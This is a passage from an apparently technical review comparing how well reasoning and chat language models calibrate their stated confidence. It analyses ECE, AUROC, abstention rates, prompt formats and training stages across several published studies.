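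However, it is unclear how much extended thinking Claude used to produce these results. The feature is optional in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the description of the main experiment gives the model's version but not its thinking setting. If thinking was off, the best-calibrated "reasoning model" was answering much as a chat model does. A separate experiment reduces this concern somewhat, because Claude was still better calibrated than o3-mini when the researchers set thinking budgets for it.

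### The missing chat models and the GPT-4 baseline

Mei and colleagues did not test matched chat models, though they could have compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Their study shows that reasoning models state too much confidence. Without a comparison, it can't show that they are more overconfident than chat models, or that reasoning training failed to help.

The study's only outside baseline is GPT-4 before RLHF. Citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the researchers give this model an "ECE of 0.7" on a subset of MMLU and note that every reasoning model they tested had a higher error. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an ECE of 0.7 would be terrible, so the figure must be a percentage, equal to 0.007.

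The figure almost certainly describes token probabilities, not stated confidence. Elsewhere, the paper cites the same OpenAI report as evidence that RLHF harms the calibration of token-level uncertainty. A model that has not yet learned to follow instructions is also poorly suited to a prompt asking how sure it is. Another early study of GPT-4, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), also used probabilities, taking the probability of the chosen option on medical exam questions. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

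GPT-4's stated confidence was much less accurate than its token probabilities. When Xiong and colleagues asked the chat version to state its confidence, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.180, though the questions differed from those used for the token probabilities. The baseline therefore compares one model's token probabilities with other models' stated confidence, and a gap between the two would be likely even if reasoning training had no effect.

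A base model would be a poor baseline even if the measurements matched. Developers of commercial reasoning models also train them to follow instructions and to produce replies that people prefer, and this can damage calibration by itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, none of them a reasoning model. The base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a version trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs. This third version was significantly miscalibrated. The study measured confidence from the probabilities of answers grouped by meaning, so it doesn't directly concern stated confidence.

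The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so the format's effect on calibration was unknown. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. In the Princeton study, the models always judged their own answers.

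Mei and colleagues blame RLHF's damage to calibration on its training objective, which is not a proper scoring rule and so doesn't reward honest probabilities. The reasoning RL that produced R1-Zero has the same flaw, since its reward ignores confidence. This is a good reason to expect that reasoning training won't remove overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that such training adds to it.

### How both positions can be true

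A reasoning model can be overconfident, with confidence that exceeds its accuracy, and still state its confidence more accurately than a chat model does on the same questions. In Yoon and colleagues' results, both were true of R1-Distill-Qwen on NonambigQA. Its ECE was a third lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its confidence was still off by almost 20 percentage points on average.

The two studies share no models or datasets, so their results don't contradict each other. To refute the claim that reasoning models are better calibrated than comparable chat models, Mei and colleagues would have needed to find lower calibration error in the chat models. They don't discuss that claim. In their 2026 version, they don't cite Yoon and colleagues and still call the uncertainty of reasoning models "an unexplored frontier".

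Relative results depend on the chat model chosen for comparison, as the repeated use of Qwen2.5-Instruct showed. Absolute results depend on the choice of questions, and SimpleQA is an extreme case because its creators kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly at least once.

Excluding questions that GPT-4 always answers correctly can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 1,000 factual questions and gets 800 right. Questions that are easy for one language model tend to be easy for others, so the exclusion might remove 600 of the model's correct answers and only 20 of its wrong ones. That leaves 200 right and 180 wrong. The model's stated confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy has fallen to 53% and its ECE has risen from zero to 0.27.

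The numbers are invented, but the effect probably accounts for some of the overconfidence on SimpleQA. The result still matters because people often ask models hard questions, and they need a model's confidence to drop as the questions get harder. The poor calibration on StrategyQA and GPQA also shows that the problem isn't limited to questions selected for GPT-4's mistakes.

### When the absolute level matters

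The absolute level of a model's stated confidence matters when a person or a program acts on the number itself. A relative improvement is enough for someone choosing between two models, and a company with staff to check only the least certain tenth of a model's answers needs only the order of the confidence values.

Suppose a firm gains $1 whenever it acts on a correct answer and loses $9 whenever it acts on a wrong one. Acting pays only if the chance of a correct answer is above 90%. At a stated 95%, the firm expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = $0.50 per answer. These are the actual results for three invented models that all state 95%:

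| Model | Share correct at 95% confidence | Average result per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 95% | gain of $0.50 |
| Overconfident reasoning model | 70% | loss of $2.00 |
| More overconfident chat model | 60% | loss of $3.00 |

The reasoning model is better than the chat model, but the firm still loses money every time it relies on the reasoning model's stated confidence, and it would do better not to act on these answers.

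Yoon and colleagues list retrieval and agents among the uses of calibrated confidence, and both depend on the absolute level of that confidence. For example, a retrieval system might search for a source only when the model's confidence is below 80%. On the question about the Pakistani minister, Claude at 40% and o3-mini at 70% would have triggered a search, but R1 at 95% would have given its wrong date without searching.

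Small errors in confidence compound in an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. If the stated confidence in each of ten steps is 95% and failures are independent, the whole task should succeed about 60% of the time. If the true chance of success per step is 80%, the task succeeds only about 11% of the time. A developer who relied on the stated confidence would give the agent far more freedom than its results justify.

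*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions that developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's confidence using questions with known answers. But these models need little correction on MMLU, while most of them need a large one on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues warn that good calibration on one dataset doesn't guarantee it on another. A correction fitted to easy questions would leave most of the overconfidence on hard ones uncorrected.

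## The case that the benefit depends on training and task

The two positions so far treat reasoning models as one class. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, preprint April 2025, revised October) separates them by training. It compares chat models, distilled models and models with further reasoning RL, all sharing a base model. On reasoning tasks, calibration improved from each kind of model to the next. On factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were often worse calibrated than the chat models, and they almost never answered "I don't know".

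### Three stages of training

The 32-billion-parameter series consists of a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct; a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B; and OR1-Preview, which Skywork made by giving the distilled model further reasoning RL on mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter series has the same structure, except that its last model, DeepCoder-14B-Preview, had its reasoning RL on coding problems. The researchers also compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model than the Qwen ones.

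Only the step from distillation to reasoning RL isolates the effect of a single kind of training. The distilled models start from Qwen2.5's base model rather than its chat model, so comparing the chat and distilled models replaces one kind of training with another. R1 is also not a direct continuation of V3, and the two differ in more than reasoning RL.

The main prompt told every model to reason step by step and give its best guess with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 and 2025, 1,500 SuperGPQA questions, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 150 logic puzzles from a benchmark called LiveBench. These are the results on the last two:

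| Model | Stage | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | LiveBench accuracy | LiveBench ECE | LiveBench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 39.4% | 0.411 | 0.603 | 42.7% | 0.472 | 0.556 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distilled | 62.6% | 0.217 | 0.798 | 73.3% | 0.152 | 0.777 |
| Skywork-32B | reasoning RL | 63.6% | 0.174 | 0.790 | 84.7% | 0.074 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 48.5% | 0.354 | 0.719 | 50.0% | 0.389 | 0.696 |
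| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning RL | 68.7% | 0.082 | 0.793 | 89.3% | 0.081 | 0.908 |

Distillation accounts for most of the improvement. At 32 billion parameters, it lowers ECE on GPQA-Diamond by 0.194, and reasoning RL lowers it by another 0.043. Accuracy rises too, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop in ECE comes from changes in the models' stated confidence.

A difference of 0.043 on only 198 questions could easily be due to chance. But reasoning RL lowered ECE in all eight comparisons, on four tests at two model sizes. Yoon and colleagues tested the same two 32-billion-parameter models on four multiple-choice sets of 1,000 questions each, and Skywork's model had a lower ECE than the distilled one on all four, by 0.009 to 0.059. Two teams using different prompts thus found that reasoning RL adds a small improvement in calibration on reasoning tasks.

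The improvement is less robust than Zeng and colleagues claim. They write that the models with reasoning RL were the best calibrated on reasoning tests at every size and under every prompt. But in their own results at 14 billion parameters, DeepCoder had a higher ECE than the distilled model on all four tests when the models answered first and rated their confidence in a second turn. Reasoning RL also slightly lowered AUROC in two of the eight comparisons under the main prompt, including GPQA-Diamond at 32 billion parameters.

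### Factual questions

For factual questions, the researchers used SimpleQA and FreshQA. FreshQA's questions are about changing facts, and some rest on a false premise. The researchers used SimpleQA's method to grade replies as correct, incorrect or "not attempted" (such as "I don't know"). They calculated ECE and AUROC from the attempted questions only.

| Model | Stage | SimpleQA ECE | FreshQA ECE | FreshQA AUROC | Not attempted, both tests |
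|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 0.625 | 0.436 | 0.726 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-14B | distilled | 0.719 | 0.523 | 0.754 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | reasoning RL | 0.705 | 0.514 | 0.738 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.623 | 0.438 | 0.732 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distilled | 0.702 | 0.483 | 0.769 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | reasoning RL | 0.624 | 0.442 | 0.789 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.515 | 0.356 | 0.740 | 480 |
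| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning RL | 0.324 | 0.299 | 0.767 | 81 |

Distillation made ECE worse at both Qwen sizes. Reasoning RL then reversed part of that increase at 14 billion parameters and nearly all of it at 32 billion. Only R1 was clearly better calibrated than its chat counterpart. On FreshQA, however, every reasoning model had a higher AUROC than the chat model, meaning that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, AUROC barely changed. The smaller reasoning models' main problem on factual questions is that their confidence is too high overall.

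*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher rates of false answers on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces. This increase would worsen calibration unless stated confidence fell as well. In a manual check of 200 cases, most of the errors came from wrong steps in the reasoning.

Qwen2.5-32B gave "not attempted" replies to about half of nearly 5,000 questions, while its distilled counterpart gave only 76. Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models may have become less able to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they had asked the models for a best guess, so replying "I don't know" went against the instruction, and the reasoning models may simply have followed it more often.

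The choice of starting model does not explain the fall, which also appeared in two models whose developers had distilled them from chat models. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions, against 2,492 for its chat counterpart, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 78, against 1,107. The researchers tested these two because the other distilled models started from the base and so might never have learned from chat training to say "I don't know".

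### How abstention distorts the comparison

If unanswered questions are left out, each model's ECE comes from a different set of questions. Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 20 questions out of 100, and state 80% confidence in every answer they give. The first answers everything and has an ECE of 0.60. The second responds "I don't know" to 50 of the questions it would have got wrong. It is right on 20 of the remaining 50, so its ECE is 0.40, even though its stated confidence is the same as the first model's.

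Zeng and colleagues addressed this by splitting the two factual tests into questions that both kinds of model attempted and questions that only the reasoning models attempted:

| Series | Model | Shared questions: accuracy | Shared questions: ECE | Reasoning models only: accuracy | Reasoning models only: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | chat | 12.5% | 0.598 | – | – |
| 14B | distilled | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% | 0.718 |
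| 14B | reasoning RL | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% | 0.690 |
| 32B | chat | 17.4% | 0.591 | – | – |
| 32B | distilled | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% | 0.717 |
| 32B | reasoning RL | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek | chat | 27.5% | 0.496 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | reasoning RL | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% | 0.371 |

The chat models were mostly right to decline the extra questions. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model answered fewer than 4% of them correctly. Its ECE of 0.717 on these questions means its average confidence could have been as high as 75%, not far below the 82% maximum that the same calculation gives for the shared questions. R1's maximum drops from 66% on the shared questions to 49% on the extra ones, so its confidence probably responded more to their difficulty.

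Selection explains part of the result at 32 billion parameters. There are about as many shared questions as extra ones at that size, so the distilled model's ECE over both is roughly the average of 0.640 and 0.717, or 0.68, which is 0.09 above the chat model's 0.59. The gap is 0.05 on the shared questions alone, so the extra questions account for a little under half of the distilled model's disadvantage. Skywork's model has a small disadvantage, and the extra questions account for about three quarters of it, since the model is only 0.009 worse than the chat model on the shared questions. At 14 billion parameters, the chat model declined less often, and selection explains very little. The distilled model is still 0.094 worse on the shared questions at that size.

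Even the shared questions are a selected sample, because they include only those the chat model answered. It may have declined the very questions on which its stated confidence would have been least accurate. Two extreme assumptions show how much this could matter for Qwen2.5-32B. If each "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, its ECE over all the questions falls to about 0.29. If the model had instead guessed on the questions it declined, with its usual confidence of roughly 76%, and had been right as rarely as the distilled model, its ECE would be about 0.66, nearly the same as the distilled model's.

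ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid the problem in their multiple-choice benchmark by scoring a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence. They point out that leaving refusals out would flatter the models that refuse most often on hard questions. Open questions like those in SimpleQA have no such natural value, because a random guess would almost never be right.

### The same models on easier questions

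Yoon and colleagues tested the same three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on factual questions and found that both reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat model. Here are the ECE values from both papers:

| Test | Study | Chat | Distilled | Reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
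| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

Model size and model family cannot explain the disagreement, since the models are the same. Size may still matter within Zeng and colleagues' results. The distilled model's disadvantage on FreshQA shrank from 0.087 at 14 billion parameters to 0.045 at 32 billion, and the far larger R1 had an advantage. But R1's better calibration could also come from its training or greater knowledge.

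Difficulty alone is a weak explanation for where the distilled model's advantage disappears. The model has an advantage on the two easier tests, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where it answered 73% and 49% of the questions correctly, but not on the two harder ones, FreshQA (36%) and SimpleQA (7%). However, hard questions raise the ECE of any overconfident model, so difficulty would reverse the comparison only if the chat model's confidence fell more than the reasoning model's as questions got harder. Between TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the opposite happened, and the distilled model's advantage grew slightly, from 0.087 to 0.102. SimpleQA is so much harder than NonambigQA, though, that the pattern could change in between.

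The prompt is a stronger candidate. Yoon and colleagues' main prompt offered ten labelled bins, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked for a bare percentage. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues also asked for a bare probability. On NonambigQA, the distilled model's ECE then rose from 0.195 to 0.380 and the chat model's from 0.297 to 0.374, which left the distilled model slightly worse than the chat model. The questions were the same, and every model gave an answer. GLM-Z1 also went from an advantage over GLM-4 to a clear disadvantage, with an ECE of 0.306 against 0.217.

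Changing the prompt hardly lowered AUROC. When the models gave a bare probability, the distilled model scored 0.770 on NonambigQA and the chat model 0.672, a wider gap than with the bins. Together with the FreshQA results, this suggests that reasoning models have a fairly stable advantage in discrimination on such questions, while their advantage in calibration depends on the prompt.

R1's improvement on SimpleQA also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn, R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, above V3's 0.500.

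No single factor explains all the results. On NonambigQA, changing the prompt changed the gap between the models by about 0.11, more than any other factor measurable from the two papers. Selection changed it by about 0.04 in the factual tests at 32 billion parameters. That leaves the distilled model about 0.05 worse on shared questions, which could be due to question difficulty, question type or remaining differences in wording.

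A third comparison, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models when it averaged results over several models on TriviaQA, science questions and real search queries. The paper suggests that short factual questions require too little multi-step reasoning to distinguish the two types. Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects in different model families.

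### Questions without an answer

Some questions have an answer that a model may not know, such as the year a minister gave a speech. Others are impossible for anyone to answer as asked. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. If the owner leaves the weight out, the model should say that it's missing or ask for it.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. For mathematics and science, the researchers took existing problems and deleted the context before the final question, keeping the complete originals for comparison.

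A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Asking for clarification or expressing serious doubt also counted. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so high recall did not come from declining to answer everything.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
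|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | chat | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | distilled | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | distilled | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 70B | before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Tülu 3 70B | after it | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | reasoning model | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The abstract gives the average loss from reasoning training as 24%. The table shows this is in percentage points, averaging losses of 20 points for the Llama pair and 28 for the Qwen pair. Relative to the chat models, the losses are 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science questions, the kind of task that reasoning training focuses on.

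The large losses come from distillation. In both pairs, developers made the reasoning model by fine-tuning a chat model on thinking traces. Kirichenko and colleagues also attribute the loss to reinforcement learning, because recall fell during that stage of Tülu 3, an open model series with published checkpoints from each training stage. But it fell by only 0.01 at 70 billion parameters and 0.02 at 8 billion. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o is also small, though they are not a matched pair. Zeng and colleagues' counts of unattempted questions show the same pattern, since nearly all of the fall at 32 billion parameters occurs with distillation. The Tülu result may still understate the effect of the much heavier reinforcement learning used to train R1, which left only 81 questions unattempted.

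Two features of the set-up could exaggerate the loss. The researchers found 88% agreement between their judge and human labels, but they checked only replies from two chat models. They also stopped the reasoning models' thinking after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:" before the reply. That cue, which the chat models did not have, encourages a model to answer rather than ask for more information. Neither feature seems likely to explain the whole loss of 20 to 28 points.

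*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the thinking traces of five distilled and hybrid models often contained doubts that did not reach the final answer. The models received mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or had other flaws, with instructions to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The abstention rate ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B.

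The researchers then interrupted the traces and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept thinking until it ran out of tokens, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one or more of the interruptions. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems by the end of the trace, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used such signals to intervene during the thinking, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. The study shows that a model can fail to abstain even when its activations indicate that a problem is unanswerable. It included no chat models, so it can't establish whether reasoning training caused the failures.

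### Why abstention and stated confidence can move apart

To decide whether to abstain, a model needs a confidence threshold as well as an estimate of its chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right can honestly either answer and state 30% confidence or say "I don't know". Training can lower the threshold for answering without changing the estimate, and the usual reward in reasoning RL encourages this.

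Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $q$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so answering pays whenever $q$ is above zero. If a wrong answer instead cost $\lambda$, answering would earn $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average and would pay only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, for example, a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that the standard reward treats abstention the same as an error. This pushes the threshold towards zero. The standard reward also ignores confidence, so it does not train the number the model states. R1 almost always answers, and models distilled from its traces can learn to do the same.

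Evidence from other models supports the distinction between estimate and threshold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) first asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, without mentioning abstention, and later had them decide whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". On a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, four chat models had similar accuracy, between 54% and 65%, but their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%, so how often a model abstains is a poor measure of how much it knows.

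Within each model, however, the two were closely linked. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, and Kumaran found the same in four reasoning models. He concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. If so, training that makes a model readier to answer could also raise its stated confidence. The small distilled models fit this account, since they abstained less and became more overconfident. R1 does not fit it, because it abstained less but its calibration improved under the main prompt.

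A model that rarely abstains may still have internal information about whether its answers are correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found well-calibrated information about correctness in the internal activations of a reasoning model that stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to state that information lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions.

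### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published comparison varies abstention, difficulty and prompt separately for the same models. A suitable experiment would give the three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models the same questions from TriviaQA, NonambigQA, FreshQA and SimpleQA, asking for confidence once in labelled bins and once as a bare percentage. Every model would have to give a best guess and a confidence, even when it would otherwise decline to answer.

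*I-CALM* (2026) already uses a prompt of this kind. The model either answers and states its confidence, or says "I don't know" and then gives its best guess and its confidence in that guess. The researchers used the prompt with GPT-4o mini, a chat model, on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. An experimenter could ask for the confidence before offering the option to abstain, as Kumaran did, so that the offer doesn't change the stated number.

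The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Abstention | The distilled model's disadvantage disappears once the chat model's guesses on declined questions count. |
| Difficulty | Within each dataset and prompt, the comparison turns against the reasoning models as questions get harder. |
| Prompt | The reasoning models lead with bins and lose that lead with a bare percentage, on every dataset. |

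Researchers would need to measure difficulty independently of the models under test, for example by the success rate of several other models on each question. To study size separately from training, they could repeat the experiment with DeepSeek's distilled models, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They could also apply reasoning RL to two copies of the same distilled model, one with the usual reward and the other with a penalty for wrong answers. If only the second copy said "I don't know" more often, but both stated the same confidence in their best guesses, the training would have changed the model's threshold for answering but not its estimate of whether it was right.

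## Whether the gain is more than higher accuracy

The largest improvements in calibration came on tests where the reasoning models also gave far more correct answers. On AIME, Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B solved 9.7% of the problems with an ECE of 0.752, while R1-Distill-32B solved 65.7% with an ECE of 0.240. A model that stated 85% confidence in every answer would show a similar drop in ECE, from 0.753 at the lower accuracy to 0.193 at the higher one. So we can't tell from these scores whether distillation made the model better at judging its answers or only better at solving the problems.

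### A limit on average confidence

Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues don't list the models' average confidence in their result tables, but accuracy and ECE together limit what it can have been. Write $\bar{c}$ for average confidence, $a$ for accuracy and $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$. Then

$$|\bar{c} - a| = \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_m w_m\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

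Overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in the sum on the left but not in the sum on the right, so the sum on the right is at least as large. The two are equal if every bin errs in the same direction. Average confidence therefore lies between $a - \text{ECE}$ and $a + \text{ECE}$, and it reaches the upper limit when every bin is overconfident.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved the same bound in another form. With $o$ for the average confidence in wrong answers and $u$ for the average doubt (one minus confidence) about correct ones,

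$$\bar{c} - a = (1-a)\,o - a\,u.$$

Their version shows how accuracy can hide overconfidence. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has $o = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$. The two terms cancel, so its ECE is zero, even though it states 90% confidence in every wrong answer.

The upper limit is usually a fair estimate for models that mostly state high confidence. An answer given with 90% confidence can be underconfident by at most 10 percentage points, which leaves little room for cancellation. The following limits are arithmetic on the accuracy and ECE that Zeng and colleagues published, not measured averages:

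| Model | Type | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 0.849 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.899 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distilled | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.885 |
| Skywork-32B | reasoning RL | 0.696 | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.921 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning RL | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.974 |

On AIME, the limit is slightly higher for R1-Distill-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B, and slightly higher for R1 than for V3. If average confidence was close to these limits, confidence didn't fall in either pair, and the large drops in ECE came from higher accuracy. The results are similar for the 14-billion-parameter models. Distillation lowered their limit on all four tests, but by at most 0.07, while accuracy rose by 11 to 35 percentage points.

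R1's results on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA are a partial exception. Its limit was 0.07 below V3's on GPQA-Diamond, which would account for about a quarter of the drop in ECE, and 0.06 below on SuperGPQA, which would account for about a fifth.

Skywork's model is a clearer exception. On AIME it was 14 points less accurate than the distilled model it was built from, but its ECE was lower because its stated confidence apparently fell by even more. Lower confidence also explains most of its small improvements in ECE on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. This may be specific to Skywork's training, since the same step from distillation to reasoning RL at 14 billion parameters changed the limit by no more than 0.01 on any test.

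On factual questions, the stated confidence values themselves changed. In Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA results, the limit was 0.08 lower for R1-Distill-Qwen than for Qwen2.5-Instruct, at nearly equal accuracy, and about 0.05 lower for the reasoning model in both the GLM and EXAONE pairs. On NonambigQA, the three reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts, and their limits were 0.07 to 0.13 lower.

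The same calculation doesn't work for Zeng and colleagues' SimpleQA and FreshQA results, because they count every question in accuracy but exclude the ones a model declined from ECE.

### Accuracy and calibration error across datasets

Mei and colleagues calculated each model's correlation between accuracy and ECE across their five datasets. It was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for o3-mini and R1, and −0.69 for Claude. In their view, a well-calibrated model would show a correlation near zero.

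Constant confidence would produce a correlation of −1 between ECE and accuracy, but so can confidence that falls with accuracy. Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin and its average confidence is $0.6 + 0.4a$, where $a$ is its accuracy. When accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, confidence falls from 96% to 72%. ECE is $0.6 - 0.6a$, so its correlation with accuracy is still exactly −1. The slope is more informative, because ECE rises by 0.6 points for each point of lost accuracy in this example and by a full point if confidence is constant.

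Five datasets are also too few to rank the models by this measure. A standard approximation gives Claude's correlation a 95% confidence interval from about −0.98 to +0.49, so the true correlation could be as strong as R1's. SimpleQA, where accuracy was far lower than on the other four datasets, strongly influences each correlation. Claude's lower calibration error is better evidence that it differs from the other models.

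*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across datasets. ECE is calculated from accuracy, so correlating the two partly compares accuracy with itself. Average confidence isn't calculated from accuracy, and it should be lower on harder datasets if the model can detect their difficulty.

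The limits in the table allow a rough check of this. V3 was 27 points more accurate on LiveBench than on AIME, but its limit was only 9 points higher. R1 was 29 points more accurate on LiveBench than on SuperGPQA, and its limit was 21 points higher. R1's confidence may therefore follow difficulty more closely than V3's, though two tests per model are weak evidence.

### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

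AUROC offers a second test, since higher accuracy can't raise it if the stated confidence never varies. These are the differences in AUROC between the chat model and the model with reasoning RL in each series tested by Zeng and colleagues:

| Test | 14B | 32B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | +0.308 | +0.320 | +0.212 |
| AIME | +0.203 | +0.233 | +0.144 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.142 | +0.187 | +0.074 |
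| FreshQA | +0.012 | +0.057 | +0.027 |
| SuperGPQA | +0.030 | +0.021 | +0.012 |
| SimpleQA | +0.010 | 0.000 | +0.010 |

The gains on LiveBench, AIME and GPQA-Diamond are mostly large, and a model with constant confidence could not have produced them. There is almost no gain on SuperGPQA and SimpleQA.

The comparison between GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA is the most informative. On both tests, R1 was about 20 points more accurate than V3, and its ECE was about 0.27 lower. But on SuperGPQA, R1's AUROC was only 0.657, against 0.645 for V3, so its confidence was hardly more useful than V3's for spotting wrong answers.

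Some of the larger gains are also imprecise. Each model answered only 60 AIME problems, five times each, and about 29 of Qwen2.5-32B's 300 answers were correct. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error of a single AUROC is roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so R1's gain of 0.074 could be due to chance.

Higher accuracy can also make reasoning models look worse, because it can lower a score called AUPRC-N. If a user flags answers as suspect, starting with the least confident, AUPRC-N is roughly the average share of flagged answers that are wrong, and a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to flag. Zeng and colleagues found that AUPRC-N often fell after distillation, and they suggest that distillation made errors harder to separate from correct answers by confidence. On LiveBench, the score fell from 0.632 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.476 for R1-Distill-32B.

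Flagging answers at random would give an AUPRC-N of about the model's error rate, which was 57.3% for the chat model and 26.7% for the distilled model. The chat model's score was 10% higher than random flagging would give, and the distilled model's was 78% higher. AUPRC-N fell because the distilled model made fewer errors, even though its confidence was more useful for finding them.

### Why AUROC depends on the mix of questions

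A high AUROC doesn't show that a model can judge its own answers, because confidence that reflects only the difficulty of the question can also score well. *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows this with a simulation. Each question had a random difficulty, which set the chance of a correct answer, and one of the simulated confidence scores equalled that chance. This score didn't depend on the answer given, so right and wrong answers to the same question received the same confidence. It still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

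AUROC also depends on how many easy and hard questions a test contains. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and states 50% on hard questions and gets 30% right. Within each group, its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, its AUROC is 0.81. With 10 easy and 90 hard questions, it is 0.62, although the model's accuracy and stated confidence on each type of question are the same.

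Reasoning training can change the mix of easy and hard questions a model finds in the same test. If a model learns to solve half the LiveBench puzzles reliably and still fails at the rest, the split between easy and hard questions is sharper than for a chat model that struggles with all of them. Its AUROC can rise because the split is easier to recognise. That is useful to someone deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at assessing its work on a given puzzle.

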